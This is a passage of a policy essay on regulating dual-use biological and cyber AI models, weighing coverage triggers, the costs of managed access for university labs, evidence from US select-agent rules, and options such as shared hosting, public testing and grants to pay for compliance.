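The list would cover too much if drafters interpreted it broadly, because a model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity also helps people design vaccines. If developers described only what they built a model for, the list would miss models it should cover. Pannu and colleagues noted in 2025 that only one of their examples had been fully achieved and validated, so most labs that answered no would have been right.

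### Expert scoring

Halstead suggests that governments judge models from published papers. Officials would draw up a list of dangerous capabilities, then regularly review the literature for evidence that existing tools have them. The Global Risk Index works similarly. A small lab would at most have to answer questions about its paper.

Experts can weigh a tool's data, function and form of release together. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* summarises a scheme by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the biosecurity programme NTI|bio. The scheme sorts tools into four risk levels. A model that predicts which proteins interact would be very low risk, and one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with data on their traits would be high risk. Users of the safest tools would face no checks, while users of the riskiest would need to document their project and have their institution's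 oversight.

A score goes out of date when someone improves the model or connects it to another tool, and new models appear constantly. The developer may also have posted the weights before reviewers see a paper. A government could ask for the paper before release, but then every lab would have to wait for an answer. Experts may overrate a tool if its authors exaggerate its performance, or underrate it if its authors never tried it on anything dangerous.

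### Capability tests

A capability test is the most direct trigger, because it measures what the model does. Testers often give language models a bank of questions or check whether they refuse dangerous requests. These methods don't suit most biological models, which don't converse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that these models cannot recognize a user's intent, so they cannot refuse requests.

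The developers of Evo 2 adapted ProteinGym, an existing set of computational tasks. If someone supplied the tasks and a pass mark, a small lab could run a test like this itself with some computing time and a person who could interpret the results. Pannu and colleagues want governments to standardise such tests and decide in advance which scores lead to which precautions, but no common approach existed in 2025.

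Computational tests show only whether a design looks plausible. Checking that it works can mean making it, which for a dangerous virus would be expensive and might cause the accident the rule is meant to prevent. Halstead thinks such testing could be riskier for biological tools than for chatbots, because it might produce new dangerous knowledge. Researchers are looking for harmless substitutes, but a model might do well on a harmless virus and badly on a dangerous one, or the reverse.

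Tests would need frequent revision as models improved. They can also miss abilities that arise only when someone combines several tools, a problem raised in *From capability uplift to capability governance*.

Narrow cyber models are better suited to this trigger. A tester can run one on copies of software with known weaknesses and count how many it finds, and no laboratory work is needed. The tester has to keep the model away from real networks. Data levels would help less here, because much of the data on software weaknesses is already public and defenders need it.

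### Harder to measure than kilograms

A factory has to weigh its chemicals, but it doesn't have to measure how toxic they are, because EPA made that judgement when it drew up the list. Data levels could work the same way, which could help answer sceptics who object that nobody can weigh a capability. Many labs use the same datasets, so a board would need to classify each one only once, and labs could then look up the result.

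The comparison is weaker for the other triggers because every new model needs its own score or test, while mercury's toxicity stays the same from year to year. A rule that relies on scores or tests therefore needs permanent staff, and its decisions will be less consistent than those made under a threshold in pounds.

A public list of dangerous models could also guide attackers. Halstead would keep the results of official reviews private for this reason. A regulator could publish the criteria and tell each developer its own result in confidence. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, similarly requires extra vetting for anyone who wants the most sensitive questions. But labs learn less from decisions they can't see, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator treats similar models alike. Data levels avoid most of this problem because they classify kinds of data and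 needn't name any model.

### What the harmless labs would pay

Any hazard test costs harmless labs money. In the earlier example, a single screen cost each of 1,000 small developers $2,000. A regulator could reduce this cost by starting with the cheapest test. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 labs spends $200 on a form about its training data, and 100 report data at level 3 or above. Experts then review those 100 labs' models for $10,000 each. The total is $1.2 million, compared with $10 million for an expert review of every model, and the other 900 labs spend only $200 each.

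The saving depends on the data being a good guide to which models are dangerous. If a lab that used only low-level data produced a dangerous model, the form would miss it. Reviewing 50 of the other 900 labs at random would add $500,000 and have only about a 6% chance of finding that model. The regulator would do better to spend the money on models that experts or other researchers had reported as worrying, using a power like EPA's to extend its requirements to a single facility.

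Some labs might also lie on the form. But under the proposed controls, whoever holds the restricted data would log each user's access, so the regulator could check a lab's answers against those logs. This check wouldn't work for older data that anyone can already download anonymously.

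## What would coverage cost open science, and who could pay?

For most of the 1,000 labs in the last example, coverage meant filling in a $200 form. A lab whose model turned out to be dangerous would pay far more, because the obvious precaution is managed access, which requires running or renting a system to check users' identity and purpose. Other researchers would also lose a tool they could otherwise download and change as they liked.

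### What open release gives researchers

Researchers publish code and weights partly so that others can check their results. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 experts for *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* and found other reasons. Outsiders find bugs and make the code more efficient. Open release can also keep a tool available after the grant ends and its developers leave, which matters because academic labs get little or no money to maintain a finished project.

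In 2024 the journal *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. Researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers hadn't had access to the code and so couldn't properly evaluate Google DeepMind's claims. Anyone could use the model through a website, but only for ten jobs a day and with a fixed set of small molecules. The letter also complained that scientists would waste time rebuilding the model, according to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Some scientists had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open model called OpenFold. Google DeepMind now lets academic users download AlphaFold 3's weights.

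Reuse is easier to count than replication. For example, 58 models in Epoch AI's database build on Meta's ESM-2. Open tests also help small groups. Rivera found 72 models with published scores on one part of ProteinGym, and a fairly small, simple model ranked tenth, ahead of some much larger ones.

It is unclear how much poorer labs benefit from open weights. Downloading the weights is free, but running them takes suitable chips and someone who can program. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) argues that a hosted model can reach more people, because the host supplies the computer and a simple way to use it. For example, the code for Pathogenwatch, which analyses pathogen genomes, is public, but nearly everyone who uses the tool does so through its website. A poor lab that wants to adapt a model to a local crop disease may still need the weights,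 unless the host lets users fine-tune the model.

Defenders also need capable tools. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and Microsoft led a study of whether sequences redesigned by AI could evade that screening. The researchers then judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish openly, so they arranged tiered access with a biosecurity organisation. A hospital that runs an open cyber model on its own machines can check its code for weaknesses without sending it to another company.

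However, nobody can recall published weights. A lab that starts with managed access can still publish the weights a year later if experts find nothing worrying, though researchers will have lost a year of easier access. Delaying publication therefore makes sense mainly for the few models that might be very dangerous.

### Did security rules make pathogen research less productive?

The best-measured precedent for the cost to science is the American select-agent rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, after mailed anthrax spores killed five people. Laboratories had to limit access to people who had passed a government security check, improve their physical security and keep detailed records. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the new rules would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400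 in the first year.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers, authors, collaborations and US funding in research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover, as a control. The table uses the study's figures as reported in *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), and the last column is calculated from them.

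| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers became more expensive without any new rules. If the same general trend affected all three organisms, removing it leaves a cost increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax papers and 1.5 times for Ebola papers.

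Even these smaller figures may overstate the rules' effect. Morse notes that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-security labs. Funding also increased after the attacks, and a grant can take years to produce a paper, so the ratio would probably have fallen for a while under any rules. Morse's objections are sound, although he has a reason to defend the rules. He works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps enforce them, and he co-chaired the committee that designed their first version.

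Dias and colleagues found that the field grew despite the rules, with more papers and more authors after 2002, and that research didn't concentrate in a few institutions. But authors left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. That pattern would be a strange effect of the rules, which restrict who may hold the live bacteria.

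Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists said the paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that others had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. She thought the rules could be much less burdensome, citing the requirement to record exact volumes when moving a sample between containers in the same lab. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

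The wider burden is harder to measure, because it includes research that nobody did. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) sets out a framework for tracing direct costs to their indirect effects and consequences for US biodefence, and for deciding what data to collect. The benefit is no easier to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

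Restricting an AI model requires no physical barriers and few guards, so a university lab should avoid much of these costs, though it could still face the paperwork. The government at first applied the same controls to every select agent, and critics said this obstructed research on the less dangerous ones. After an executive order in 2010, a federal panel picked 13 agents for stricter security. An AI law could have tiers from the start, with very few models in the top one.

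### Why university labs object to managed access

Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right precaution for current biological tools, partly because it is unclear how dangerous they are and partly because most academic groups couldn't afford it. A lab that keeps its weights private has to provide servers, build an application programming interface (API) through which users send requests, and maintain both, usually with no extra money or staff.

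Suppose a lab rents one suitable chip at $2 an hour and leaves it on all year, which costs $17,520. If a quarter of an engineer's time costs another $30,000, the lab spends about $47,500 a year on a tool it could have posted online for almost nothing. A popular tool might need ten chips, raising the total to about $205,000. A company can charge its customers for this, but an academic lab that charged enough to cover its costs would exclude some of the users it wanted to help.

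The work might do little for anyone's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion and tenure committees at the University of Virginia, says that those committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It adds that persuading them to value open software at all took years, and that most still wouldn't count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A young researcher who took the precaution would then lose time that could have gone into another paper. Unlike the hosting bill, this problem would be cheap for universities to fix, since they write their own promotion criteria.

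Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, argued that a developer can't control other people's copies of its model, so holding it responsible for them would discourage it from publishing weights. University labs would probably have had no duties under the bill, but many academics build on companies' open models and could have had fewer to work with.

Supporters of lighter rules can point to voluntary steps developers have already taken. In March 2024 protein designers published ten commitments on responsible development, and 186 people had signed them by April 2025. Carter and colleagues welcomed the commitments but noted that the signatories still had to work out how to implement them. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design isn't a hazard until someone makes it, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory testing.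 Rivera accepts this for now but expects better tools to reduce the testing needed. Voluntary commitments also don't cover developers who don't sign, and careless developers are probably the least likely to sign.

Rivera also reports that leaving virus data out of the training of Evo and the open version of ESM3 barely affected either model's general performance, so most users lose very little from this voluntary precaution. But such exclusions have not proved to be lasting safeguards once the weights are public.

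The cost objection is strongest against a law that makes each lab build its own system, and much weaker if someone else pays. Rivera wants the US government to expand public computing facilities so that academics could host future high-risk models there.

### How managed access would work for one lab

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework's checks depend on a tool's risk level and how it is released.

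| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same users, if a specific project requires the tool | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

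Suppose a university lab plans a model to redesign a harmless virus used in gene therapy, so that patients' immune systems don't block the treatment. Before training it, the lab compares the plan with a list of ways people could misuse eight kinds of tool. It also considers whether the model will learn from new experimental data, produce designs unlike anything known, or work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello put a model like this at level 3 and note that it is unlikely to work for other viruses. They would prefer biosecurity experts to help with the assessment, but admit that many developers have no access to them.

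The lab could then publish its code and withhold the weights, which may be enough for other scientists to judge its methods. Withholding the weights protects the model only if the training data are private or the training is expensive. Rivera puts the training compute of RFdiffusion, a well-known protein design model, at about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Repeating that run would cost roughly $2,000 or less at the price implied by Epoch AI's estimates. If the code and data for such a model were public, withholding its weights would do very little to protect it.

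The lab then checks its users. For API access to a level 3 model, it checks each person's email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. Someone without a university address can offer a reasonable explanation instead. Anyone who wants to download the weights faces further checks. The lab might hold a video call or inspect a government identity document, then look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a level 4 model, it would also ask for project plans or grant documents, and might call one of the person's colleagues.

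A person who downloads the level 3 model must agree not to share it, though the lab can do little if someone breaks that agreement. With an API, the lab can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and question the user or cut off access. Several people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought even simple monitoring would help. A few added that an API with basic identity checks could make it harder for AI agents to use the tool unsupervised.

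Finally, the lab has to publish its paper. Many journals and funders require open data and tools, and some researchers have had to negotiate over what they could hold back. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. An anonymous reviewer would need the journal to vouch for them.

A lab would spend more on checking applicants if it offered its model as a download than through an API, but it wouldn't have to pay to run the model. Suppose 300 people apply in a year and staff time costs $50 an hour. If the fuller checks for a download take two hours per person, they cost $30,000. The simpler checks for an API might take ten minutes each, or $2,500 in total, but the lab would also have to pay the $47,500 for a chip and an engineer, bringing the total to $50,000. For a lab with a small budget, the download is therefore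 the cheaper option, but it gives the lab less control over the model.

The history of select agents suggests which checks are worth paying for. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from an American supplier, using false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. The paperwork raised no suspicion, and the supplier approved the account and posted the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police recovered the vials unopened. But no affiliation check would catch a malicious insider, and investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters probably came from a federal laboratory.

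Checks can also exclude honest users. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to judge each application. Another believed some scientists might refuse to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

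### Who could bear the cost

A government that covered small developers could still relieve them of much of the expense. The table compares four ways to do it.

| Option | Who does the work | Which developers it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | The lab, with the funder's money and supervision | Unfunded and anonymous ones, and foreign ones with other funders | Yes for select agents; only in part for AI tools |
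| Shared hosting | The host checks users and runs the model | Anyone who posts weights elsewhere, including anonymously | Partly |
| Public testing | Government testers, using a model the lab supplies | Anonymous ones, and foreign ones if it serves only residents | For language models; a proposal for biological tools |
| Tax credit | The developer, which pays first and claims later | Those that owe no tax, most foreign ones and anonymous ones | For some other rules |

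Funders have the advantage of already dealing with most university labs. They could pay for hosting in the original grant and require the lab to assess its model before release. *Select Agent Awards*, which sets out procedures at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), offers a precedent. NIAID staff add select-agent terms to the relevant grants, and reviewers visit foreign laboratories that plan select-agent research. A funder can therefore reach developers abroad, where its own country's AI law might not apply.

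Carter and colleagues found that academic funders rarely invest in platforms for managed access to AI tools, though the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has committed to one for its own tools. If a three-year grant pays for a tool's server, the lab will have to find more money in the fourth year, shut the tool down or publish the weights. A funder could avoid this by paying a permanent host instead of each lab.

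Shared hosting would also reduce duplicated checking. Suppose the same 300 people want to download tools from 20 different labs. If every lab spends two hours on each person, the checks take 12,000 hours. If a host checks each person once, they take 600. At $50 an hour, that reduces the cost from $600,000 to $30,000. The host would still have to ask about particular projects for the riskiest tools.

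All of Us, an American programme that gives researchers access to genetic and medical records, already has a system like this. A user's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for the user, who must then complete training and pass an exam. After that, the user describes each new project but doesn't have to apply for access again. Making the institution responsible also gives it a reason to supervise its researchers, as with the restaurant company that monitors its outlets.

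Existing AI platforms do only part of this. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence, but users who download the weights can run them unobserved. Several companies host biological tools for paying customers, mainly for commercial reasons. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and staff to host even very large models. But some foreign scientists might not trust an American government laboratory with their work, so an international host might attract more of them. Any host would be expensive to run and would have to offer developers something useful, such as free computing, because they could post their weights elsewhere.

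A small lab may not know whether its model is dangerous, and a public testing service would help it find out. Rivera proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that has done related work on language models, help define which capabilities of biological tools are worrying and how to test for them. CAISI may lack the biological expertise, so he wants it to work with other agencies. The service would be of little use until they agree on what to test for. It would also hold copies of the most worrying unpublished models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. And a lab whose model tested as dangerous would still have to pay for managed access.

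Tax credits would mainly help profitable companies. The United States offers one for disability access, under which a small business can claim half of what it spends between $250 and $10,250 in a year. A credit for AI with the same limits would give a profitable start-up only $5,000 back on a $20,000 compliance bill. A university that pays no income tax or a start-up still making losses would get nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash. A cash credit would in effect be a grant, but the government would have less control over how the developer spent the money.

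Large AI companies could pay some of this cost. New York and Illinois already charge large frontier developers for administering their laws, and a legislature could add the cost of a shared host. Agents can make biological tools easier to misuse, and the most capable agents come from these companies. That is a reason to charge them, even though they could fairly object that they didn't build the tools.
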